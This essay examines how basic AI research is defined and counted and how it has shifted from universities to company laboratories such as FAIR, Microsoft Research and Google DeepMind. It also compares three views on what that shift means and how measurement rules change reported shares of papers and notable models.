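# Basic AI research in companies and universities: who does it, who pays for it and who can read it

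## What basic AI research is and how companies came to do it

Basic research in artificial intelligence (AI), also called fundamental research, is the search for new knowledge about how machines learn, reason or perceive, without a particular application in view. For roughly the field's first half-century, universities did most of this work, largely on public money. Since about 2012, companies have hired many of the leading researchers, built laboratories around them and bought computing power on a scale that few universities can match. Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all employ people who do basic research as at least part of their job.

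The move raises questions about who sets the direction of the science and who can read the results. Answering them requires defining terms carefully, because basic research is much harder to separate from product work in AI than in, say, astronomy.

### What the statistics count

Most governments take their definitions of research and development (R&D) from the *Frascati Manual 2015*, the current edition of a guide to measuring research that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has maintained for more than half a century. It divides R&D into three types. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research is also original investigation, but it has a specific practical goal. Experimental development uses existing knowledge from research and practice to make or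 improve products and processes. In the OECD's computing examples, studying the properties of general algorithms for large streams of real-time data is basic research, studying how spammers operate in order to cut spam is applied research, and a start-up that turns researchers' code into a marketing product is doing experimental development.

The word "particular" means that a researcher can hope a result will be useful and still be doing basic research, as long as no one use is the target. The OECD calls this oriented basic research when people expect it to produce a broad base of knowledge that will help with present or future problems. Pure basic research is done without that expectation. When a project's type is unclear, the OECD recommends asking how far off an application is and how wide the range of possible applications is. The further off the application and the wider the range,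 the more basic the research.

US agencies define basic research a little differently. In the survey that measures business R&D, it is work aimed at new knowledge "without specific immediate commercial applications or uses", according to *Definitions of Research and Development* from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the government's R&D statistics office. Because of the word "immediate", a company that studies how language models store facts, hoping for a better product in four years, could report that work as basic.

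The survey also depends on how companies classify their own spending, and they sometimes change their classifications. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) divides the national total into $138 billion of basic research (15%), $174 billion of applied research and $625 billion of development. During data collection for that year, some companies revised their reporting to remove spending that did not meet the definition of R&D, which lowered the total enough that it is not comparable with those of earlier years.

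Company accounts are even less useful. US accounting standards, which NCSES reprints, have one category for research, defined as a search for new knowledge in the hope of a better product or process. They don't require companies to separate basic research from other research. AI research is also hard to identify because the OECD's list of research fields includes computer and information sciences but not AI.

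### Performers and funders

Statisticians distinguish the organisation that carries out research, the performer, from the organisation that pays for it, the funder. Suppose a chip company gives a university laboratory $500,000 to study why some neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers) need fewer examples than others. The same $500,000 appears as university R&D in a table of performers and as business R&D in a table of funders.

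One sector often funds R&D that another performs. In 2023, the US federal government funded $142 billion of R&D, measured in 2017 dollars. NCSES reports that federal laboratories performed $61 billion of it, universities $44 billion and businesses $27 billion.

Most studies of AI research count published papers, which show who did the work far better than who paid for it. Researchers usually call a paper an industry paper if at least one author lists a company affiliation. If the professor and students in the example list only the university, their paper is academic, even though a company paid for all of the work, but it becomes an industry paper if one of the students also lists a summer employer such as Google.

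### Pasteur's quadrant

The split between basic and applied science got much of its authority from Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed US wartime research. His 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier* made the case for public funding of basic work. In his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*, the political scientist Donald Stokes argued that Bush had combined two things that vary separately: whether researchers seek fundamental understanding, and whether they have a use in mind. Separating them gives four categories of research.

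| | No use in mind | Use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research: Niels Bohr looking for a model of the atom | Use-inspired basic research: Louis Pasteur founding microbiology while working on fermentation and disease |
| **Does not seek it** | No famous name | Pure applied research: Thomas Edison developing electric lighting |

The scheme spread well beyond the argument about funding, and large surveys in many countries have used it to classify individual scientists by what motivates them (Tijssen, 2018, *Anatomy of use-inspired researchers*).

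Much AI research sits in Pasteur's box. Statisticians could count a lot of it as oriented basic research, but the OECD's two tests often give conflicting results in AI. A new way of training networks may look basic because it works for text, images and protein sequences alike, and applied because a company may be able to put it into its next model within months. The thing under study is also often for sale. Unlike most physicists who study crystals, a researcher who works out why a chatbot fails at arithmetic is explaining her employer's product, and her explanation is usually a large part of fixing the fault.

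### Three cases

A neural network's architecture is the plan of what its parts compute and how they connect. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. In 2026 John Langford, then at Microsoft, and colleagues proposed a variant, the full-bandwidth transformer, which uses recursion to get better performance from a model of a given size. According to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026), the researchers trained models with one billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on up to 400 billion tokens, or word fragments. These models matched or nearly matched standard transformers trained on about 50% more text.

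The design is broad enough to count as basic research, since it would suit almost any language model and the researchers weren't targeting any one product. Microsoft could also report it as basic in the US survey if it had no immediate plan to use it. But Langford wanted it used. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, a blog post about why he left Microsoft, Langford (2026) complains that he could not get new methods seriously considered for the company's models. The researcher's aims place the work in Pasteur's box, though it could pass for Bohr's if judged by the company's plans.

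University researchers do very similar work. The Kempner Institute's *Research Roundup* (2026), from a Harvard centre that studies natural and artificial intelligence, features a paper by Ege Çakar and Cengiz Pehlevan on attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to look back over earlier text. Their version has a fixed memory budget and learns what to keep in it. A statistician would probably classify this as university basic research. It differs from Langford's project mainly in who did the work.

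A scaling experiment is harder to place. Researchers train a series of models that differ in size, in the amount of text or in compute (the processing power that training uses), and measure each model's error on text it has not seen. The errors tend to fall along a smooth curve, roughly

$$L(C) \approx A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the error, $C$ is the compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that the researchers estimate. In an influential study of 2020, a group at OpenAI found $\alpha$ to be about 0.05 for compute, so doubling the compute multiplies the error by $2^{-0.05}$, or about 0.97, a cut of some 3%.

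Nobody designed that regularity, and explaining it is a theoretical problem. Companies also use it to decide how large a model to train next. In one of the OECD's chemistry examples, studying a class of polymer reactions under various conditions is basic research, tuning one reaction to yield a material with given properties is applied research, and scaling up the tuned process is development. By analogy, varying the size of models to find the curve is basic research, using the curve to choose the size of the next release is applied research, and the full-sized training run is development. The same team can do all three with the same code, in which case the label depends on which part of the work someone asks about.

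Theorems are the easiest results to classify as basic research, because the OECD's definition explicitly includes theoretical work, but some concern the making of commercial products such as chatbots. The Kempner Institute also lists a paper by Audrey Huang and colleagues that develops a theory of policy optimisation in post-training, the stage at which developers turn a model that has learned to predict text into a usable assistant. Under a rule from US budget officials, quoted by NCSES, research with broad applications in mind can be basic, such as a study of how plant genomes change, but optimising the genome of one crop species cannot. A theorem about post-training in general resembles the study of plant genomes, while an analysis that shows only how to improve one company's method resembles the crop work.

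### From university departments to company laboratories

Governments paid for much of early AI. From the 1960s ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department (now DARPA), financed large groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. According to NCSES, federal funding for R&D in all fields peaked at 1.86% of US economic output in 1964 and had fallen to 0.63% by 2024. Business funding rose from under 1% in the 1960s to 2.54% in 2024.

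Companies had done basic research before, most famously at AT&T's Bell Labs. Rick Rashid, a computer scientist from Carnegie Mellon, founded Microsoft Research in 1991 (AI Engineer, *Microsoft Research*), and it was the model among software companies. It recruited heavily from universities. In 2010, for instance, Microsoft announced that Peter Lee, who had worked at Carnegie Mellon before moving to DARPA, would run its Redmond laboratory (Microsoft, 2010).

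Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, changed the scale of this research. Google started the Google Brain project in 2011, and the Stanford professor Andrew Ng was one of its founders. In *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*, Ng (2026) recalls that Nvidia, which makes graphics processors (GPUs), gave his teams at Stanford and Google resources to train networks on its chips long before most people thought this was a good idea. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network they trained on GPUs.

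In 2013 Google bought the start-up that had grown out of Hinton's laboratory and hired all three men. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, an economic study of AI researchers' careers, treat the sale as an early signal of researchers' wider move out of universities. Also in 2013, Facebook, now Meta, founded a laboratory that became known as FAIR, for Fundamental AI Research. Yann LeCun stepped back from full-time work at New York University to lead it. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010 to build general-purpose intelligence.

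OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit, saying that they could work for the general good if they didn't need to make a financial return. In 2019 its leaders created a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns, because they expected to need far more money for compute than donors would give. In October 2025 they converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in which the nonprofit holds a minority of the shares. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, was a public benefit corporation from the beginning. Google merged its two large AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind in April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

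### The laboratories in late 2026

FAIR still exists, but within a Meta division built for another purpose. Joelle Pineau, who had led the laboratory for two years, announced her departure in spring 2025, and Fortune (2025) described widespread doubt about the laboratory's future. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure that year. At the end of June, in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025), Mark Zuckerberg put FAIR and the company's AI product teams together in the new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI. LeCun had little enthusiasm for the division's goal. Weeks earlier, another article in Fortune (2025) had noted that he avoided even the term "artificial general intelligence". He left Meta in November.

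By then Wang had split the division into four teams, including FAIR. Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*, which draws on a Bloomberg report, said FAIR would continue its long-term work, while BTW Media said Wang would steer its results more directly into Meta's models. Later appointments lean towards practical use. In June 2026 Meta made Dawn Song, a computer scientist from Berkeley, its vice-president of AI research, and Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, reported her view that the next frontier is agents that are "economically valuable". Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, reported that four months later Meta let go the staff it had hired in June from Virtue AI, a security start-up that Song had co-founded, which puts her own position in doubt. Some researchers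 at FAIR may well still follow their curiosity, but there is little sign that Meta wants the laboratory for that.

Microsoft Research appears to have fared better. It closed its Silicon Valley laboratory in 2014, but its managers assured academics in the *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community* that more than 1,000 people remained. It still describes its work as fundamental research, and it opened a laboratory in Singapore in 2025. GeekWire reported that Igor Tsyganskiy took over from Peter Lee as its head in 2026.

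The dispute is over AI Frontiers, the part of Microsoft Research closest to language models. Microsoft Research set up the laboratory in October 2023, and it grew to about 50 people. In early September 2026 Microsoft moved it into Microsoft AI, the much larger division that builds the company's own models. Langford, who had helped to found AI Frontiers, describes Microsoft AI's philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research". He grants that bigger models are better and that, for a business, the returns to scale are easier to predict than the returns to research. But he objects that research pays too. Experiments at ByteDance suggest that a variant of the full-bandwidth transformer might match a model twice its size, which would save a great deal of money in an industry whose investments approach a trillion dollars. He did not go back to Microsoft Research either, because he saw no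 path from there to real use and feared that good work no longer protected a group from reorganisation.

Microsoft, by contrast, promises on its AI Frontiers page, which EconoTimes cites in an update of 14 September, that the laboratory will continue its research on agents and models. In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, from earlier in the year, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for both models with "real product impact" and research breakthroughs. Although Langford is an unhappy former employee who had spent about two months in the new division, his account is better evidence on the narrow question of whether Microsoft AI had a place for open-ended work on new architectures that autumn, because he reports what happened when he proposed new methods there. Microsoft's page went up within weeks of the move and can only show what the company intended.

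Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do basic research as well as selling models. Some of this research has little to do with chatbots. For example, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Accounting rules do not require these companies to disclose how much they spend on research with no particular product in view, so the amount is not publicly known.

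Several well-known researchers have started their own companies. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford co-founded World Labs the same year, and developers had access to its Atlas system by November 2026. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. LeCun's new company is AMI Labs, according to LabIndex, a directory of AI laboratories. Investors fund all of them, and other companies want to hire their staff. Luke Metz went from OpenAI to Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and had joined Meta by August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

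## Three views of the move to industry

Few people dispute that companies now build the leading AI models, but people disagree about how this affects basic research. Some hold that company dominance harms the public, others that company laboratories add to basic science, and others that universities and companies still do different parts of the work, so neither could replace the other. Several people who hold one of these views also accept parts of another.

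### Company dominance harms the public

Neil Thompson and Nur Ahmed of MIT and Muntasir Wahed of Virginia Tech published the best-known case for worry in the journal *Science* in 2023. Eastwood, in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, reported it for MIT's business school, and the researchers restated it, with remedies, in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*. The argument runs:

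1. Leading AI research needs large datasets, compute and highly skilled people, and a few companies hold most of all three.
2. Basic and applied work overlap in AI. The models that companies sell are often the ones that researchers must study or extend to learn something new.
3. A company that leads in applied work therefore also influences which basic questions researchers take up.
4. Companies choose work that pays, and this sometimes differs from the work that the public needs.
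5. People outside the companies lack the means to check company systems or to build alternatives.
6. So where profit and the public interest diverge, nobody has the capacity to act for the public.

The overlap between basic and applied work matters most here because without it, universities could keep the basic half of the field and leave the expensive half to companies, as they do in medicine. Thompson compares AI with drug development. A university laboratory can find a new drug target, such as a protein that a disease depends on, at a reasonable cost, and a company can then pay for the clinical trials. The university can do its part well without running a trial. Thompson thinks AI cannot be divided this way. Developers build a new version of ChatGPT on top of the whole existing model, so an outsider with an idea for improving it needs the model, which the company owns. The transformer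 also shows the overlap, because companies put that basic result into their models almost at once.

Companies can steer a field in this way without instructing anyone. Researchers compare their systems on standard tests called benchmarks, and Ahmed expects young academics to follow the companies' benchmarks instead of "thinking about things differently". Ahmed also told a reporter in 2023 that many academics had dropped lines of research because they lacked the compute and engineers to compete, according to *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, a press article reposted by beSpacific.

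The premise about checking company systems combines two problems, money and access. Thompson says one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build a different model and compare the two, which is expensive. But the example in the Brookings article mainly required access. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested face-recognition systems that companies were already selling and found gender and racial bias. A university that cannot afford to build a rival model may still be able to audit one if the company gives it access.

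Ahmed, Thompson and Wahed want universities to have enough data, compute and skilled people to examine company systems, and to build public-interest models where companies won't. They do not want universities to do any fixed share of AI research. Thompson says it isn't "something to vilify" that industry is better at AI research, because this brings cheaper and better products. The remedies fit this limited aim and include public computing facilities, money to keep professors in their posts and easier immigration for researchers. Ahmed has also suggested an international effort like CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. A rise or fall in universities' share of papers would therefore neither prove nor refute the three researchers' case.

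Meredith Whittaker, who worked at Google before becoming one of the industry's best-known critics, goes further in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She argues that AI's celebrated advances came mainly from the data and compute that a few companies had accumulated, not from fundamental breakthroughs in technique. Universities that want to study such systems therefore depend on the companies, which gain influence over what the public knows about AI and the business behind it. She compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and dissenters suffered for it. In a passage that the sociologist Antonio Casilli shared on a mailing list, she adds that companies fund their weakest critics, often groups that work on AI ethics and take the industry's present form for granted. In her view, more public compute would not by itself solve the problem. She wants scholars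 to begin by openly acknowledging their dependence on the companies and the compromises they make themselves.

Thompson's project at MIT is an awkward test case because it openly takes money from Microsoft and IBM, among others. The money did not stop the group from publishing its complaint. Whittaker might answer that the complaint is mild, because the group asks for more resources for academics and would leave the companies as powerful as before.

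Her claim about breakthroughs is the weakest part of her argument. The transformer was a new technique as well as a way to use more compute, and Thompson's group counts it as basic research. But her argument holds without the claim, because if companies also produce much of the science, universities depend on them even more than she says.

A good objection is that all of this concerns building the largest models, which most research doesn't involve. Klyman, Bao and colleagues wrote in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) that no university could build a leading system on a par with industry's. But in the same year, several universities overtook the companies in the number of papers on large language models, according to *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025).

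The reply draws on the same count, whose authors think that collaboration with companies and access to open models, many of them built by companies, probably helped the universities. Academics who can study only what companies release still depend on those companies, however much they publish. That seems right, but anyone who argues it also concedes that outsiders can do a great deal with a released model. The harm depends heavily on whether companies keep releasing models.

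### Company laboratories add to basic science

A Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, makes the opposite case in ITIF's *Tip of the Iceberg*, a defence of Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argues in a similar way from inside the industry. Put together, their case is:

1. Important AI research often needs more money, for longer and with less certainty of success, than public grants or ordinary investors provide.
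2. A very profitable company can pay for it out of its other businesses, back several approaches at once and survive the failures.
3. Companies also have engineers, compute and demanding practical problems that university groups lack.
4. Their laboratories have used these advantages to make fundamental advances, among them the transformer and AlphaFold.
5. Much of the benefit reaches people who did not pay for it, through papers, free software and trained staff. Economists call such a benefit a spillover.
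6. So company laboratories enlarge basic science, and a government that broke up or hobbled these companies would lose research that nobody else would do.

ITIF argues that a company with a large, profitable business can fund research for longer than investors or government grants usually allow. It says investors usually want returns within five to ten years and grants run on even shorter cycles, while an important technology may need decades. Its example is Google Brain, which it says began without a clear commercial use, as a test of whether deep learning would work at sufficient scale, when most AI researchers had given up on it. ITIF puts the income from the resulting technology at over $10 billion a year. It also argues that only companies of this size can compete with firms backed by the Chinese state.

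The five companies spent $227 billion on R&D in 2024, by ITIF's count, but that figure includes development, which accounts for most national R&D spending. Several of ITIF's examples of patience are also bets on products. Alphabet's X division lost hundreds of millions of dollars in a single quarter while working on projects such as internet balloons and glucose-monitoring contact lenses. Amazon lost over $25 billion in five years on its devices business, which sold Alexa speakers at or below cost. These cases show that rich companies will tolerate large losses, but they don't show that the companies will pay for knowledge with no particular use in view. Google Brain is much better evidence for that.

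Hassabis expresses most clearly the idea that companies take on harder problems. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) describes how DeepMind chooses scientific questions. It looks for problems whose solution would open whole new branches of research, and which have an enormous number of possible answers, a clear objective to optimise, and enough data (or a good enough simulator) for a system to learn from. Predicting a protein's shape met every condition. This approach is ambitious and scientific, but it leaves out any question that nobody knows how to score.

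Hassabis also says that about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry came from Google Brain, Google Research or DeepMind. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026) reports the figure and treats it as partly a positioning statement. Google DeepMind makes a vaguer version of the claim on its website. The percentage can't be checked because there is no agreed list of breakthroughs, and Hassabis has an interest in the figure being high. Still, the transformer alone makes it hard to deny that company research has been fundamental.

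*The Next Bell Labs*, an online essay, applies the argument to the future and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the likeliest hosts for a successor to AT&T's laboratory. AT&T's telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs, and these companies hold today's scarce resource, compute. Under the essay's plan, a company would reserve 15% of the GPU hours in a designated budget for exploratory work. Researchers would normally publish their fundamental research after a panel had checked it for dangerous or commercially sensitive results, but the company would keep the training of giant models to itself. The essay acknowledges that this plan for what the companies could do is speculative.

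The same author raises a serious objection. Bell Labs relied on a monopoly's regulated income, whereas today's AI companies answer to investors and face hard competition. The danger is that budgets will gradually tighten and managers will push researchers towards short-term projects. Bell Labs struggled after the break-up of AT&T. Spillovers may also shrink. Four leaders of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) complain in *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) that company laboratories are becoming less open, and they mention six-month embargoes on papers at Google DeepMind.

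AlphaFold raises a separate doubt about how much the companies added. DeepMind and a public partner, the European Bioinformatics Institute, published predicted structures for about 200 million proteins. But DeepMind trained the system on about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over 30 to 40 years, which Hassabis says was "just about enough data". The companies' scientists also mostly trained in universities, where some would have done fundamental work had they stayed. So the companies' net addition to science must be smaller than their list of achievements suggests.

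Defenders have decent answers. The protein data was public for years before DeepMind made such good use of it. ITIF notes that nearly all results of more traditional corporate R&D stay inside the company, so AI companies may still be more open than most even after a partial retreat from openness. Meta and Google gave away PyTorch and TensorFlow, software that AI researchers everywhere use, and Google still releases its open-weight Gemma models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Bell Labs also hired many scientists away from leading universities, as the essay's author points out, and the universities survived. But these answers don't explain why a company with impatient investors would keep paying for the research, so they don't show that the money will last.

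### Universities and companies still divide the work

In February 2025 a group drawn mostly from American universities argued that academic and company research are complementary. Gill (2025), in *Securing America’s Future in AI*, wrote up their discussion for the Computing Community Consortium, a body through which computer scientists plan long-range research. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, two professors at the National University of Singapore, came to a related conclusion by a gloomier route. Their combined case is:

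1. Companies tend to improve existing methods and products. Academics can spend five or ten years on an idea and try many approaches without showing a return.
2. As a result, academic teams produce more of the unusual ideas, and company teams produce more of the large and widely used systems.
3. Universities train most of the researchers that companies hire.
4. Judging and criticising AI systems takes people who don't sell them.
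5. So neither side can replace the other, and governments should pay universities to do their own part well.

There is some evidence for the claim about unusual ideas. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found academic teams ahead on novelty and company teams ahead on citations and leading models, and called both contributions nearly irreplaceable. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026), which compares papers and patents on language processing, also puts academics ahead on novelty. Liang and colleagues measure novelty by how unusual a paper's combination of references is, so a high score does not mean the idea is good. Findings also conflict on whose papers do more to redirect later research. Liang and colleagues found that company teams' papers do, while *Visibility Is Not Disruption*,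 a student project by Chow and Poon at the University of Hong Kong, found that those of purely academic teams do.

The holders of this view disagree about the role of universities. Gill's group thinks that universities still originate much of the science. It cites the "Tire Tracks" chart, a National Research Council diagram of how academic and industrial research have fed the computing industry, as evidence that neither kind of research displaces the other. In a June panel summary, the Computing Community Consortium (2025) likewise credited academics with unexpected breakthroughs, sometimes made by leaner teams than those in large companies.

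Chesterman and Loy concede far more, saying that universities cannot compete at the technological frontier and may soon be unable to claim that they lead in discovery. They want universities to concentrate instead on judging the quality of research, recording where data and results came from, auditing models and acting as a counterweight to private interests. In effect they replace the older division between basic and applied work with one between producing knowledge and checking it. They also accept most of what Thompson and Ahmed say has gone wrong, including the influence of profit on what researchers study. Chesterman and Loy suggest that groups of universities might be able to afford compute that no single university can, and they point to Masakhane, a grassroots network that builds language software for African languages, as an example of organisation making up for a lack of money.

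But universities may not be able to do even their own part, which in this view includes training students. The Stanford group says that universities lack the compute, the data and the mix of researchers and software engineers to teach students to build large models. Professors also have trouble auditing models they cannot see inside. Some observers think the change has already gone too far. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of norms in the field, says that academia has lost its role as the driving force of AI technology, and it connects company dominance with narrower topics and less openness.

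Joint projects may help less than hoped. The study of language-processing papers and patents found that mixed teams resemble company teams in the novelty of their work. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2025), who examined information retrieval, the science behind search engines, found that collaboration let each side specialise but also made their topics more alike. If this pattern holds in other fields, the partnerships that Gill's group recommends could reduce the difference that makes universities worth funding separately.

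Gill's group replies that research at the frontier may get cheaper. Its example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model showed in January 2025 that good engineering could save a great deal of money. But DeepSeek has far more compute than a typical university department, so the example is weaker than it first seems. A stronger reply is that many fundamental questions have never required the largest models. For example, proving a theorem about how post-training works doesn't take a data centre. Universities can keep doing such work as long as someone pays for professors and students. Thompson and the Computing Community Consortium mainly disagree about whether the questions that don't need the largest models are also the ones that matter most for AI.

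### What would settle the disagreement

The disagreement is partly about values. Whittaker cares most about who holds power, while ITIF cares most about American strength against China, and counting papers will not settle that difference. But most of the premises are factual claims that someone can check.

One question is who produces AI research. If companies lead in every kind of output, little division of labour between companies and universities remains to defend. If universities write most of the papers and companies build most of the leading models, people on all sides can claim support from the evidence, and they will disagree instead about which output matters more.

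Concentration is a separate question, because a large company share of the research could belong to five firms or five hundred. Thompson's group and Whittaker both fear control by a handful of firms, and hundreds of competing companies would worry them less. ITIF expects concentration and defends it, arguing that very few organisations can afford work on this scale. Its case also requires the research to be done by firms with large profits, since those profits are supposed to fund long-term work.

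Judging how long company funding will last requires knowing why companies provide it. A firm that needs basic research to understand other people's discoveries or attract good staff has a reason to keep funding it through a bad year, but a firm that pays because it happens to be rich does not. Microsoft Research's continued existence fits the first description fairly well, while the changes at FAIR look more like the second.

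How much company laboratories add to science depends partly on what universities lose. If a professor joins a company and publishes no more than before, while the students and colleagues left behind publish less, science as a whole loses, even though the company publishes more papers. If the department fills the post quickly and the professor does better work with better equipment, science gains. It may still gain if the department takes several years to recover.

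It is easy to show that company researchers favour different topics from academics, but this doesn't prove that companies steer the field. That would mean the same academics would have chosen other questions without companies' money, tests or job offers. Companies may instead have sought out people who already liked deep learning.

What companies still publish affects all three views. If companies keep their results private, spillovers shrink and outside critics have less to examine. This would also affect universities, because some of their recent growth in language-model research probably depends on models that companies chose to release.

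## Who produces AI research now

Universities write most AI papers, and companies build nearly all of the best-known AI models. Companies' share of AI research therefore varies widely with the measure. For 2019, Akcigit and colleagues put their share at 32% of papers, 68% of the people and 95% of patents.

The usual baseline is the 2023 *Science* article by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, who measured three kinds of output.

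| What they counted | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author | 22% in 2000 | 38% in 2020 |
| The ten largest AI models, by sector of origin (three-year average) | 11% from industry in 2010 | 96% in 2021 |
| Time for which industry, alone or with universities, held the best result on 20 benchmarks | 62% before 2017 | 91% since 2020 |

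Companies' share of large models changed the most, and size is also what money buys most directly. In image recognition, company models averaged 29 times as many parameters as academic ones in 2021. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson use size as a proxy for a model's capabilities and the compute behind it. Size suits their argument about who can build and check large systems, but it is a weak measure of basic research because the largest model may not be the one that teaches researchers the most.

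Their benchmark figure counts joint work as industry work. It was already 62% before 2017, so companies contributed to most of the leading results before the transformer existed. Some individual tests changed much more. In sentiment analysis, judging the emotional tone of a text, university teams working alone held the lead 77% of the time until 2017 and never from 2020 on. The figure also counts only the leader on each benchmark, so it leaves out a university model that comes a close second.

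### Who writes the papers

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared the machine-learning papers of leading American companies and universities. Nearly all the big company laboratories published far fewer papers than the universities. Company papers attracted more citations, but since 2010 papers by university authors alone have made up a stable majority of each year's 100 most cited. Most papers on that list with company authors also had university authors.

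Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has newer figures for the whole field, which produced about 258,000 publications in 2024. Among those whose authors' institutions are known, universities account for 68.1%, government institutions for 12.4% and companies for 11.5%. The company share is much higher in the United States, at about a quarter. However, Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39% of the year's publications, so the comparison probably leaves out a good part of the literature.

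The 11.5% share is far below the 38% reported in *Science*, partly because the two figures cover different sets of papers. Stanford HAI uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue that includes thousands of minor journals and conferences, while Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson looked only at leading conferences, where companies publish a larger share of the papers. The figures also differ because the two sources use different rules for deciding what counts as a company paper.

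### What one company author does to the count

A paper usually counts as industry research if at least one author works for a company. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) sorts about 24,300 papers from five major AI conferences by their authors' employers. University authors alone wrote 81% of the papers, company authors alone wrote 5%, and the two groups wrote 14% together. The usual rule therefore counts 19% as industry papers, compared with 5% if every author must work for a company.

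| Rule | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one author from the sector | 19 | 95 |
| Half a paper to each sector for joint work | 12 | 88 |
| All authors from the sector | 5 | 81 |

Companies contributed to 19% of the papers and universities to 95%. The first row adds up to 114% because it counts joint papers twice.

The rule can also make a share grow when little has changed. If students on ten of the 81 university papers also list a summer employer next year, the company share under the first rule rises from 19% to 29%, although universities still have authors on 95 papers and companies still write only five by themselves.

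Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson tried other definitions of an industry paper and got much the same results, so the rise since 2000 is probably not caused by their choice of definition. Industry's share of papers, however, does depend on the definition. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) found that the definition made an even bigger difference at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. They extracted authors' institutions from the PDFs of 20,549 papers published from 2010 to 2023, because databases often leave institutions out. They identified 1,919 joint papers and 18,353 with no company author, which leaves 277 by company authors alone. Companies therefore had an author on 10.7% of the papers and wrote 1.3% by themselves.

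The share of joint papers at these conferences rose from about 2018, peaked around 2020 and 2021, and then declined. Since about 2013, roughly four in five joint papers have had a first author from a university. The first author of an AI paper typically writes it, so university researchers seem to have led most of the work that the usual rule credits to industry.

Affiliations can also understate company involvement. Färber and Tampakis found only 18 papers in their data with an author who listed both a university and a company. That number is hard to believe, because LeCun and other well-known professors have held company posts for years. The database probably recorded a single employer for many such people, and some authors may have listed only one. When only the university is recorded, a joint project can look purely academic even if the professor spends half the week at a company.

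### How a model becomes notable

Companies made 87 (91.6%) of the 95 notable models from 2025 that Stanford HAI counted. Companies and universities made five together, universities alone made one, and the other two came from elsewhere. The split was similar in 2024, when companies made nearly 90% of the models and universities made none, according to Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

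The research group Epoch AI keeps the list behind these figures. To enter its database, a model needs reliable documentation, and its developers must actually have trained it, which rules out purely theoretical proposals. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the page that sets out the criteria, says staff then mark a model as notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It has more than 5,000 citations.
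- Its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- More than a million people use it each month.
- It was the best model in existence at a task of real interest, which developers normally show on a recognised benchmark.
- It has a similar level of historical significance.
- Epoch AI's staff judge it to be at least as notable as models that meet the other conditions.

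University models will rarely qualify on cost or monthly users. The cost threshold rises as companies spend more, reaching $5 million once somebody has spent $500 million on training a model. Citations take years to accumulate, and when Stanford HAI copied the list in February 2026, hardly any model from 2025 could have had 5,000. A university model from 2025 therefore had to beat every other model at something or persuade Epoch AI's staff that it mattered. Some academic models may join the list later, as their citations grow.

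Epoch AI has also changed its conditions for including a model. The *Epoch Database Guide*, an earlier document, required only 1,000 citations and had no cost condition. Epoch AI's staff also keep adding older models, so Stanford HAI warns that its totals for past years may not match those in previous editions. These changes make small differences between editions unreliable, but they could not plausibly reverse a count of 87 to one.

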